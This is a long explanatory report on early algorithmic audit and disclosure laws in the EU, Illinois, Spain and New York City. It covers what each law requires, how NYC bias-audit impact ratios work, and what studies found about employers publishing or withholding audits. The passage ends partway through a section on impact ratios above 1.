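# The measured effects of early algorithmic audit and disclosure laws

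## What the four laws require and how they were meant to work

Algorithmic audit and disclosure laws require organisations to disclose information about the software they use to make, or help make, decisions about people. Depending on the law, the organisation must provide a notice, an explanation, a copy of someone's data or the results of a statistical test. Four of the earliest laws have been in force long enough for researchers to measure their effects. The access right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect in January 2020 and Spain's Rider Law in August 2021. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023.

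All four laws rest on the expectation that people who learn how an algorithm treats them or others will act on what they learn. Because organisations can comply without any further effect, testing that expectation means asking separately whether they complied, whether anyone used what they disclosed, whether they then changed what they do, and whether the people affected fared any better.

### The GDPR's right of access

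Article 15 of the GDPR lets any individual ask an organisation whether it holds personal data about them and, if so, demand a copy. The organisation must also provide details such as why it uses the data and who receives it. These duties apply only when someone makes such a request, known as an access request. The organisation normally has one month to answer, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests.

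Article 15(1)(h), the part that concerns algorithms, obliges the organisation to disclose certain automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. The decisions are those in Article 22, which rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. EU-OSHA's *Spain*, a case study from the EU's workplace safety agency, follows European data protection authorities in reading "solely" to mean that no human takes part in the decision. So a delivery company whose manager confirms each suspension that a program proposes can argue that it owes the courier a copy of the data but no account of the logic. The courier can respond that the duty applies "at least" to fully automated decisions, so it is not limited to them.

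National data protection authorities enforce the right. They can order an organisation to answer and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An individual can also go to court and claim compensation. On paper, these are by far the heaviest sanctions in any of the four laws.

### Illinois's video interview law

The Illinois law is much narrower. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2023) applies to employers that ask applicants for jobs in Illinois to record video interviews and then analyse the recordings with AI. Before the interview, the employer must notify each applicant that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. It may not use AI to analyse the video of anyone who refuses. It may share a video only with people whose expertise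 or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant, and it must delete the video within 30 days of the applicant's request.

Applicants can refuse consent, but the Act does not require the employer to offer them another way to compete for the job, so refusing may end their application. The Act also does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

The Illinois General Assembly added a second duty, to report demographic data, in *Public Act 102-0047*, which passed in 2021 and took effect in January 2022. The duty applies only to an employer that relies "solely" on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview. The employer must record the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and do not get an in-person interview, and of those it hires. It must send these figures to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by December 31 each year. The department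 then has until July 1 to report to the governor and the legislature on whether the data show racial bias. The Act sets no numerical test for bias and does not cover sex.

The Act, as the state compiled it in 2023, also contains no penalty. It gives no agency the power to inspect or fine an employer, and it creates no express right for an applicant to sue. An employer whose recruiter glances at the ranking before sending invitations can conclude that it has nothing to report. If the department has no filings, that could therefore mean either that the law covers no employers or that covered employers are not complying.

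### Spain's Rider Law

Spain's Rider Law, published in the official gazette (BOE) as *Ley 12/2021* (2021), gives the information to workers' representatives. It amended the Workers' Statute, Spain's basic employment law, in two ways. It added a presumption that couriers who deliver goods through digital platforms are employees. It also added Article 64.4(d), which gives the works council, elected by a company's employees to represent them, the right to be told the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or continued employment, including profiling.

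Despite the law's nickname, Article 64.4(d) covers any company with a works council, not just those that use delivery riders. A supermarket chain that schedules shifts by software must provide the same information as a food delivery app. Eurofound's *Spain* (2023), an entry in a database run by the EU's agency for research on working conditions, lists no threshold of company size. The requirement also has a broader trigger than the GDPR's, because it applies to any system that affects decisions, even when a manager is involved.

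The law is less clear about what the company must hand over. Its preamble leaves trade secrets intact, and EU-OSHA describes uncertainty over how much the duty covers. The Spanish labour lawyer Adrián Todolí, on whom the case study draws, reads it as a right to a general explanation of how a system works before it is used on particular cases. On that reading, a works council could learn that lateness lowers a courier's score, but not why a particular courier lost a Friday evening shift. Adigital, a trade association whose members include delivery platforms, objected that an algorithm has thousands of parameters and that companies would struggle to isolate the relevant ones. Trade unions had wanted a public register of algorithms as a fallback for cases where a company refused to explain, but the final law left it out.

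Law 12/2021 sets no penalty of its own and is enforced through general labour law. Under that law, Spain's Labour and Social Security Inspectorate can treat a failure to inform workers' representatives as a serious infringement, punishable by a fine of €751 to €7,500. The works council can also take the company to court.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) is the only one of the four to require an audit. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for a job or promotion.

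The law's reach depends on what counts as substantial assistance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the term narrowly. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's judgement. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score, a résumé review and an interview is therefore outside the law, even if the score determines the outcome in many close cases.

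Location and timing further limit the law's scope. According to DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the job must be based at an office in the city at least part-time, or be remote but tied to an office there, or the employment agency using the tool must be in the city. Software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific post.

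Employers must also give a transparency notice to job applicants and employees up for promotion who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. In the council's text, it must also "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but under the department's rule no employer has to provide an alternative process. The rule also lets an employer notify applicants through one general notice in the jobs section of its website. Once that notice has been posted for ten business days, the employer can use the tool on applicants for any vacancy, including one advertised the same day, so an applicant may have no time to respond before the employer uses it.

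The penalty for each violation is small, but penalties can add up. The law allows up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using a tool without an audit is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify someone. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, reproduces the department's schedule: $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second, and $1,500 for each one after that. If the city charged an employer for 30 consecutive days of unaudited use, the employer would owe $43,725.

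The city has to learn of a violation first, though, and the department invites the public to complain. Its guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know. The department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and the law does not stop candidates from bringing civil suits.

Before enforcement began, Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit standards, predicted that most employers would settle for minimum compliance. He was commenting on the penalty rule in DCWP's *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), whose title reflects other matters the department regulated at the same time. Auditors, vendors and employers had told ForHumanity that they did not know what would satisfy the audit requirement. Carrier had an interest in the matter,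 since ForHumanity was offering the city its own audit criteria. The department's later rule removed much of the ambiguity by fixing a minimum calculation.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A New York bias audit centers on the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing each rate by the highest gives impact ratios of 1.0 for men and 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and again for combinations such as Asian women or Black men.

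Some software gives every applicant a score and leaves the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then finds the median score for the whole sample, works out what share of each group scored above it, and divides that share by the highest-scoring group's share to get the impact ratio. This method can miss differences among the highest scorers. If 50 men and 50 women apply and 25 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, even if men have all ten of the best scores. An employer that interviews only the ten best scorers would then interview no women.

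Impact ratios are also unreliable for small groups. In the department's worked example of a résumé screener, men and women are selected at nearly equal rates, with a ratio of 0.979 for women. Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of 17. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, provided the summary still gives the number of applicants and their selection rate. This avoids a noisy figure, but it also means that the smallest groups can go without the ratio that the audit is meant to produce.

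A published ratio might not describe the employer that publishes it, either. The rule allows several employers to pool data from their use of the same tool and rely on one audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely entirely on data about other companies' applicants. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real data for a statistically significant result, but they may not use software to infer anyone's race or sex. They count people who did not state their race or sex as "unknown" and leave them out of the calculations.

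Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law. According to the department's guidance, the law requires no particular action after an audit, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

Readers usually compare these figures with the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978 that EEOC (2024) reproduces. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the US agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. Under the rule, federal agencies generally take a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example above have a ratio of exactly 0.80; if 39 had advanced, it would have been 0.78. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the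 numbers are tiny or the applicant pool is unusual. An employer can also justify adverse impact by showing that its selection method is valid for the job. The New York audit does not include that step, so the ratio alone cannot distinguish a biased tool from one that measures a real difference in relevant skills.

Federal support for this arrangement is weakening. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. It objected to disparate-impact liability, which can hold an employer responsible for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group more than others. The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) pointed out, and employers can still face such claims.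 But the government's personnel agency, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and the EEOC is preparing to rescind them too. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

None of this alters the New York calculation, which the city wrote into its own rule. The categories are more vulnerable to federal changes because Local Law 144 takes its list of sexes, races and ethnicities from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. In July EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form, and on December 8 the commission voted 2–1 to end the reporting requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers'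 race* (2026). The city may have to write the categories into its own law if it wants the audits to have a secure legal basis.

### From disclosure to a better outcome

For any of these laws to help someone, the organisation must make its disclosure, and somebody must read and understand it. That reader must then act in a way that gives the organisation a reason to change its software or how the software is used. Finally, the change must leave applicants or workers better off. The laws differ most in who is meant to read the disclosure.

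| Law | Intended reader | What the reader can do | What might move the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | The individual whose data the organisation holds | Correct the data, contest a decision, complain, sue | An order, a fine or a court judgment |
| Illinois video interview law | The applicant; for the race data, a state department | Refuse consent; report bias to the governor and legislature | Loss of applicants; the prospect of a stricter law |
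| Spain's Article 64.4(d) | The works council | Bargain over the system, call in the labour inspectorate, sue | A collective agreement, a fine or a court judgment |
| New York's Local Law 144 | The job seeker or employee up for promotion | Ask for an accommodation, apply elsewhere, complain, sue under other laws | Bad publicity, loss of applicants, the risk of a discrimination suit |

A job seeker is poorly placed to use the disclosed information. She needs the job, she may see the notice only once, and a table of impact ratios describes groups when she wants to know how the software will treat her. A works council is better placed because it deals with the same employer year after year, can hire experts and already negotiates over pay and hours. EU-OSHA reports that Spanish unions hoped to use the information in bargaining over prices, task allocation and ratings. The Rider Law's preamble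 also ties the presumption of employment to verifiable information about how platforms run their business, since that information helps to show whether a courier is really self-employed. But platform couriers are scattered, change jobs often and may have no works council. Those whom the company still treats as self-employed cannot elect one.

The laws can also work if nobody reads the disclosures. An employer that must publish an impact ratio may test its software early and fix or drop it before publishing. Commissioning an audit may alert a manager to a problem. Evidence that few people read the disclosures would therefore weaken the case for these laws but not settle it. However, an employer that expects a poor figure may instead avoid publishing it by deciding that the law does not cover its tool.

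That last option exists because most of the triggers depend on facts that only the organisation knows, such as whether a score outweighs every other criterion or whether a human really took part in a decision. The organisation therefore makes the first judgement about its own coverage, and often the only one. This freedom, which researchers call scope discretion, is widest in New York and in the Illinois reporting duty. It matters less for a basic GDPR access request, because almost any organisation that holds someone's personal data must answer, but it matters again when the person asks about the logic of a decision.

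### What each kind of study can show

Scope discretion also limits what outsiders can measure. The most direct way to study the New York law is to count the audits and notices on employers' websites. This shows how much information reached the public, but it can't produce a compliance rate because outsiders don't know how many of the employers without an audit were using software that needed one, a situation researchers call null compliance. Reading the published documents closely can also reveal missing categories, old data or low ratios, but only for employers that chose to publish, who may well be those with the most favorable results.

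Official records of complaints, filings, inspections and fines show what an agency received and what it did to enforce the law. A low number is hard to interpret on its own. Few complaints could mean that employers behaved well or that applicants did not know about the tools. Fieldwork can help explain such numbers. By interviewing auditors, managers or union officials, researchers can learn why a company decided that it was exempt, or what a works council did with a document it received. However, the samples are small and limited to people who agreed to talk, and they may prefer to give a flattering account.

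Test requests suit the GDPR particularly well because the duty to answer is clear from the start. A researcher or volunteer asks an organisation for data that it almost certainly holds, then records what comes back and when. The share of adequate replies therefore measures compliance with the basic access right. Court cases examine fewer organisations in more depth. A judge can interpret a disputed phrase and order a company to produce what it withheld. But people who sue tend to have unusual grievances or a union's support, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary request would achieve.

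Experiments are the best way to establish cause. If researchers show an audit result to some participants at random and withhold it from others, a difference in behaviour between the groups comes from the disclosure. But people choosing among imaginary employers, or managers in a simulated hiring task, might behave differently with a real job at stake.

It is hardest to measure whether people fared better. That requires data on hiring rates, pay or working conditions from before and after a law took effect, ideally compared with data from similar organisations that the law did not cover. The four laws produce little of this data. New York's audits are published yearly, but a rise in the impact ratio for women does not necessarily mean that they fared better. The ratio can rise without any change in how the tool treats applicants, because a different set of people applied or because the vendor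 pooled its data with other employers'. It can also rise because the tool advanced fewer men, which does not help women.

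## How many New York employers published audits, and why others did not

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports organised a search of 391 employers' websites for bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search found audits from 18 employers. Employers, auditors and lawyers have since said that many companies decided they were exempt, and that some paid for an audit but did not publish the results.

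### The search of 391 employers

The researchers began with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, according to the university's careers office. They added companies ranked among the country's top 100 internship providers, along with employers whose audits they had found in an earlier pilot search. They then removed businesses far from New York City or with no presence in the United States, which left 511, and drew 391 of those at random.

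The searchers were 155 students in a Cornell lecture course, who took part for extra credit. After an hour's training, they looked for audits and transparency notices as a job seeker might, spending no more than 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Each student first searched one employer that a second student also searched, then three more with less overlap. They searched from October 24 to November 9, 2023. The researchers asked students to record anything that might plausibly count, then checked the submissions and discarded those that did not qualify.

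| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports found | Transparency notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice that, in the researchers' view, met the law's requirements. The two duties apply to the same tools, so an employer that must provide one document must normally provide the other. Some employers may have sent the notice to applicants by email or post, which the law allows. The students would not have received these notices because they did not submit applications.

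The 18 audits could overstate or understate how common publication was. The pilot search had found audits from 14 employers within a month of the law taking effect, and the researchers added those employers to the list of 511 from which they later drew their sample of 391. A random sample of that size would include about 11 of the 14, so many of the 18 audits may have come from employers already known to have published one. The publication rate among the other employers would then be lower than 5%.

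But the students also missed some audits. Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask for corrections, and the 26 that completed its survey supplied two audit reports that the students had not found. If the students missed audits at the same rate among the other 365 employers, they missed about 28 more. The true number is probably lower, because employers with audits had more reason to reply, but even a handful more would change the total noticeably.

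The sample is also skewed towards employers that hire graduates for professional jobs. Retailers that screen thousands of applicants for hourly work may use different software, and may disclose more or less about it.

Other early searches found similarly few audits. For *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023), an article in the trade publication Cybersecurity Law Report, Fleischer-Black checked the city's 20 largest employers and companies that auditors listed as clients. With tips from lawyers and auditors, he found audits from five companies: Bloomberg, Morgan Stanley, NBC Universal, The Hartford and Frito-Lay. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the number online in March 2024 at about 20 and noted that some earlier ones had disappeared. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116. They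 gathered audits wherever they could find them instead of sampling employers, so their larger total is not evidence that the 5% rate has risen. The city keeps no central register from which to count the audits.

### What a missing audit can mean

Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted no audit and the public cannot tell whether it is complying with the law. A company that reads every résumé by hand and a company that is hiding a bad audit both fall into this category.

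The researchers list seven possible causes of a missing document. The right-hand column below applies the city's rules to each of them.

| Possible cause | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it has decided wrongly |
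| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has had an audit done but is withholding the results to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It has had an audit done and sends the notice to applicants by email or post | Not by leaving the notice off its website |
| It has posted the document where few people will find it | Perhaps, depending on how well hidden it is |

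The researchers could not calculate a violation rate because the websites did not show how many of the 267 employers with New York openings were using a covered tool. If only the 14 employers that posted audits were using one, every covered employer met the duty to publish. If 200 employers were using one, including those 14, then 186 failed to publish, a violation rate of 93%.

Neither figure is easy to rule out. Fleischer-Black cites studies finding that about 75% of large companies use automated hiring tools, which would be about 200 of the 267. But those studies count many kinds of tools, and the city's definition is narrow. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people involved in the audits, and they judge that many and perhaps most of the hiring tools on the market fall outside that definition.

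Companies sometimes publish audits when they don't have to, so the number of published audits isn't an exact count of compliant employers either. They may publish in case the law applies to them, or to look better than their competitors. In the Cornell search, one employer had posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software was not an automated employment decision tool. In the pilot, five of the 19 audits came from software vendors, which have no duties under the law.

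The Groves report compares the 20 or so published audits with the roughly 200,000 employers in the city and concludes that the penalties were too small to make companies comply. The comparison can't show this, because many of those employers are presumably small businesses that have never bought hiring software. Weak penalties may still have kept the number of audits down.

Wright and colleagues suggest removing most of the uncertainty by applying the law to any software that turns data about applicants into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. A researcher who learned that a company used such software would then know that it owed an audit. At present, the researcher would also need to know how much weight the company's managers give the score relative to other factors.

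### How employers came to consider themselves exempt

The Consumer Reports survey went to 387 employers, and 26 of them (under 7%) completed it. Of those, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The other three said it applied in some way, and two of them supplied a bias audit. The researchers could not check the answers. The 23 may include both employers that had no hiring software and employers that used it but judged it exempt.

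Paul White of Resolution Economics, a firm that audits workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black that several clients had put their audits aside after the city issued its final rule in April 2023. The clients said that people played too large a part in their decisions for the software to meet the rule's test of substantial assistance. Jey Kumarasamy of the law firm Luminos Law had heard the same argument from many companies and thought it reasonable.

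This argument is less convincing when the software decides whose application a person reads. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 30. The employer can say that a person weighed many things in choosing among those 30, but the ranking alone ruled out the other 470. K.C. Halm, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Fleischer-Black that this arguably amounts to relying solely on the software, which would bring the employer back under the law. Kumarasamy said that recruiters often do not read the lowest-ranked applications, although employers told him that they didn't trust the scores blindly. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, raised a similar doubt about "knockout" questions, which reject anyone who lacks a requirement such as a certificate. An employer that combines enough of these questions in sophisticated software may need an audit, but nobody could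 tell Sherer how many was enough.

Because coverage depends on how an employer uses a tool, two companies can lease identical software and have different duties. An applicant to both might find an audit at one and none at the other, and an outsider has little chance of showing that the second company misjudged its duties. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the organisation's own account of the study, points out that a manager may in practice pay more attention to the score than to anything else, and that it is not clear how anyone would find out.

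Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments that the city received in January 2023, in the last round of consultation on its rule. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, predicting that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Several of the researchers' interviewees blamed the narrow definition on lobbying by software vendors and large employers. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral. But what White and Kumarasamy saw among their clients fits the civil society groups' prediction.

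Sherer suggested that some companies read the duty to "publish" results as a duty to show them to active candidates and not to the public. This argument is much weaker and hard to reconcile with the law, which requires employers to post a summary on their websites.

A company can also avoid the law by not using its software for New York jobs. One employer in the survey said it had done this to comply, but still used automated tools elsewhere. This is one of the few reported cases in which the law changed what an employer did rather than what it published. Kumarasamy had heard other companies discuss the idea but did not know whether any had gone ahead. The lawyers cautioned that New York is too large a labour market for many companies to treat separately, and that removing its unusually diverse applicants from the pool could worsen a tool's impact ratios elsewhere.

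Even if the employer's account is accurate, its New York applicants may not have fared better. Human screening replaced the software and whatever bias it had, and no law requires the employer to disclose how biased the human screening is. Wright and colleagues nevertheless think the law is most likely to have an effect this way, by making employers stop and discuss what their tools do and whether they need them.

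### Finding and reading the documents

The students struggled to find the documents, though the law was designed on the assumption that this would be easier. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a transparency notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time without finding either. Employers that had posted the documents put them in various places, such as the website footer, a careers FAQ page, a drop-down menu or a downloadable PDF.

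The right documents were also hard to recognise. Large employers' sites were full of privacy notices, diversity reports, financial audits and pay gap reports, and only 31% of the records that students flagged as possible bias audits were bias audits. In some of the statements that students took for transparency notices, the employer told applicants that it did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them alone. An employer that does not rely on automated tools alone can still be covered by the law.

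The audits gave little help to applicants who found them. A typical report was a PDF that named the auditor, the employer and the vendor, with tables of selection rates and impact ratios. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. The law does not even require employers to explain that a lower impact ratio means a larger gap between groups. Only three of the transparency notices mentioned what types of data the tool used.

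Employers do not publish impact ratios for their recruiters, so even an applicant who understood the tables could not tell whether a person would do better or worse than the tool. A Black woman who saw that a tool had an impact ratio of 0.85 for Black women might prefer to have a person read her application, but the employer does not have to offer her a human reviewer.

These findings are better evidence of whether people can find the documents than of whether they can understand them. Unlike most applicants, the students had been told what to look for, so a typical applicant would probably find fewer audits. Applicants may see notices more often than the students did, because some employers send them by email. The evidence on understanding comes from the researchers' own reading of the reports, and they did not test how well job seekers understood the documents.

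### Getting the data for an audit

Some employers may have wanted an audit but struggled to complete one. To learn how audits went in practice, Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and held interviews with 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024. Eleven worked for organisations that carried out audits, including data science firms, consultancies and law firms. Two prepared companies for audits, and one certified others' audits. The other three were an AI governance consultant, a consultant who had worked for a maker of candidate assessments, and a data scientist at an employment platform.

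An auditor needs records of how the software treated each applicant and of each applicant's sex and race. The employer is legally required to obtain the audit, but it usually leases the software, and the vendor may hold the records. The law does not require the vendor to share them, so the employer and the auditor have to persuade it to do so. Vendors worried about exposing their software or sensitive data, and two interviewees described non-disclosure agreements as a hindrance. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to clients' compliance.

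Employers' own records could be just as much of a problem. Some employers had never asked applicants for their sex or ethnicity and took this as proof that they could not be biased. Auditors said that people in the field sometimes guessed the missing data from applicants' names, which the city's rule forbids. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the US population is. An impact ratio calculated this way cannot show how the tool treated women, since nobody knows which applicants were women.

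The city also left auditors considerable freedom to choose which records to analyse. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, and the study contains no evidence that anyone had. Partway through, the city switched from counting scores above the average to counting scores above the median, which caused further delay and extra work.

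The law requires auditors to be independent, but interviewees disagreed about what that meant. Some thought auditors should only measure and report. Others also advised on fixing problems, and many worked for companies they already knew. Interviewees also said some employers had done early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate accounts, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

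The interviewees did see some benefits. One said the audits had got clients talking about how they used AI and had given each one a single document describing its system. Several offered training or advice beyond the audit, and two said this work paid better than the audit. They therefore had a commercial reason to believe that audits change companies, and the study includes no interviews with the companies' staff that could confirm this.

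### Audits that employers paid for and did not publish

According to Wright and colleagues, several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Groves, whose report draws on the same 17 interviewees as *Auditing Work*, also describes auditors who prepared reports that clients chose not to publish. If the tools were covered and in use, these clients were breaking the law.

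Employers' reasons for not publishing an audit come mostly from other laws. Local Law 144 does not punish a low impact ratio, but an employer that posts one below the four-fifths mark gives a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," someone with experience at a software vendor told Groves. No federal agency has promised to spare employers that publish in good faith. Even a ratio above 0.8 is not a complete defence, so an employer with good results may also see some risk in posting them.

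Not publishing an audit is also risky, but less so for an employer that does not expect the city to notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. An employer that estimated a 1 in 100 chance of being caught would face an expected cost of $5,475, compared with the legal fees and damages of a discrimination suit. When the researchers published their study, they knew of no complaints to the city. They suggest that some lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is the safer choice.

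The published audits are consistent with other employers withholding poor results. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in them, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors they interviewed thought that many tools on the market, and possibly most, fail that rule. One employer had taken its audit down before the researchers began their search, and a copy that others saved shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

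Other factors could also explain why so few ratios were low. Only 13 of the 18 published reports were distinct, so the 386 ratios describe few tools. Employers also left out 20% of the ratios under the city's 2% exemption for small groups, which would remove some erratic low figures even if no employer was hiding poor results. The tools that employers chose to audit may also have been better than average. Some companies, including the insurer The Hartford and the snack maker Frito-Lay, did publish poor ratios, below 0.8.

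The auditors' accounts are therefore the stronger evidence that some employers withheld results, but they have limits. The auditors described their clients' motives at second hand and could not name the clients, and nobody has counted the unpublished audits. Not every auditor with a published audit agreed to take part. The accounts are also not fully independent, because White and Kumarasamy, who explained to Fleischer-Black why companies were not publishing, are among the interviewees Groves thanks. Together the accounts establish that selective publication happened, but not whether it explains a few of the missing audits or most of them.

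The interviews also date from the law's first seven months, when employers had little idea how strictly the city would enforce it. Some auditors told Groves that clients preferred to wait and see. Those clients would have had little reason to change their minds. The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note to employers from the law firm DLA Piper. The federal government's retreat from disparate-impact cases may since have made employers less afraid to publish a low ratio, although applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

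## What the published New York audits contain

More than half of the bias audits that researchers have found in New York contain at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths mark. Most also leave out some applicants because the auditor did not know their race or sex, so the true ratios could be much higher or lower than the published ones.

These findings come from Gerchick and colleagues, who collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. There are more audits than reports because one report often covers several tools or jobs, and the researchers counted each combination separately.

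### How the researchers built the collection

The six researchers searched for audits on and off for more than a year. They looked through employers' careers pages, job adverts and privacy policies, ran keyword searches, and compared their list with those of other researchers. An audit on an auditor's website often led them to several more by the same firm.

Researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They compared this figure with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the city's definition of a tool that requires an audit.

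Employers and auditors often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They still lost one report, which disappeared from its website before they had checked their figures against it.

The audits came as written reports, slides and web pages, mostly in formats that a computer could not read directly. The researchers extracted some tables with software, typed in others by hand and checked every entry against the original. In some audits, the selection rate for a group did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. The researchers kept these figures as printed because correcting them would have meant guessing, so their statistics include some of the auditors' mistakes.

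The audits often lacked basic facts. In 86% of them, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has argued for stricter audits. The team published its data and code, so others can check the results.

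### How many ratios were below 0.8

In the collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. The researchers also counted each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, and 23% of the sets had a low ratio. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a White group. The others showed no clear pattern.

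Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. *Null Compliance* counted individual ratios and found that only nine of 386, or about 2%, were low, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

An audit that Pfizer posted shows how much it matters whether one counts ratios or audits. In *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), the human resources consultancy DCI Consulting tested the vendor HireVue's assessments, which place applicants in a top, middle or bottom tier. DCI published 14 impact ratios for the adaptability assessment, and 13 were above 0.8. The other was 0.79, for women of two or more races, a group of 63 among roughly 11,000 applicants. That is 7% of the ratios, but it puts the whole audit among the 53% with a low ratio.

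An audit that covers every group has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. In *Null Compliance*, 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8. If each ratio independently had that chance of being low, about 42% of such audits would have at least one low ratio. This is only a rough guide because low ratios probably cluster in particular tools, but it suggests that the two studies' findings differ much less than their headline figures. The remaining difference could easily come from the samples, since the earlier study had only 13 distinct reports, all from 2023.

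The 53% figure also gives a lot of weight to a few companies. One report can count as five audits if it tests a vendor's software for five traits. HireVue's assessments appear many times because DCI tested several traits and several employers posted the results. The figure therefore does not mean that 53% of hiring tools have a low ratio.

A low ratio can be good for a group. HackerRank, which makes tests for programmers, had its plagiarism-detection software audited. That software "selects" applicants it suspects of plagiarism, so a group with a low selection rate is better off. Gerchick and colleagues therefore left HackerRank's tools out of their analysis of ratios.

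### Why some ratios were above 1

Under the city's rule, an auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Almost all of these seem to be DCI's audits of HireVue assessments, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI's work for HireVue appears to make up about half of the collection.

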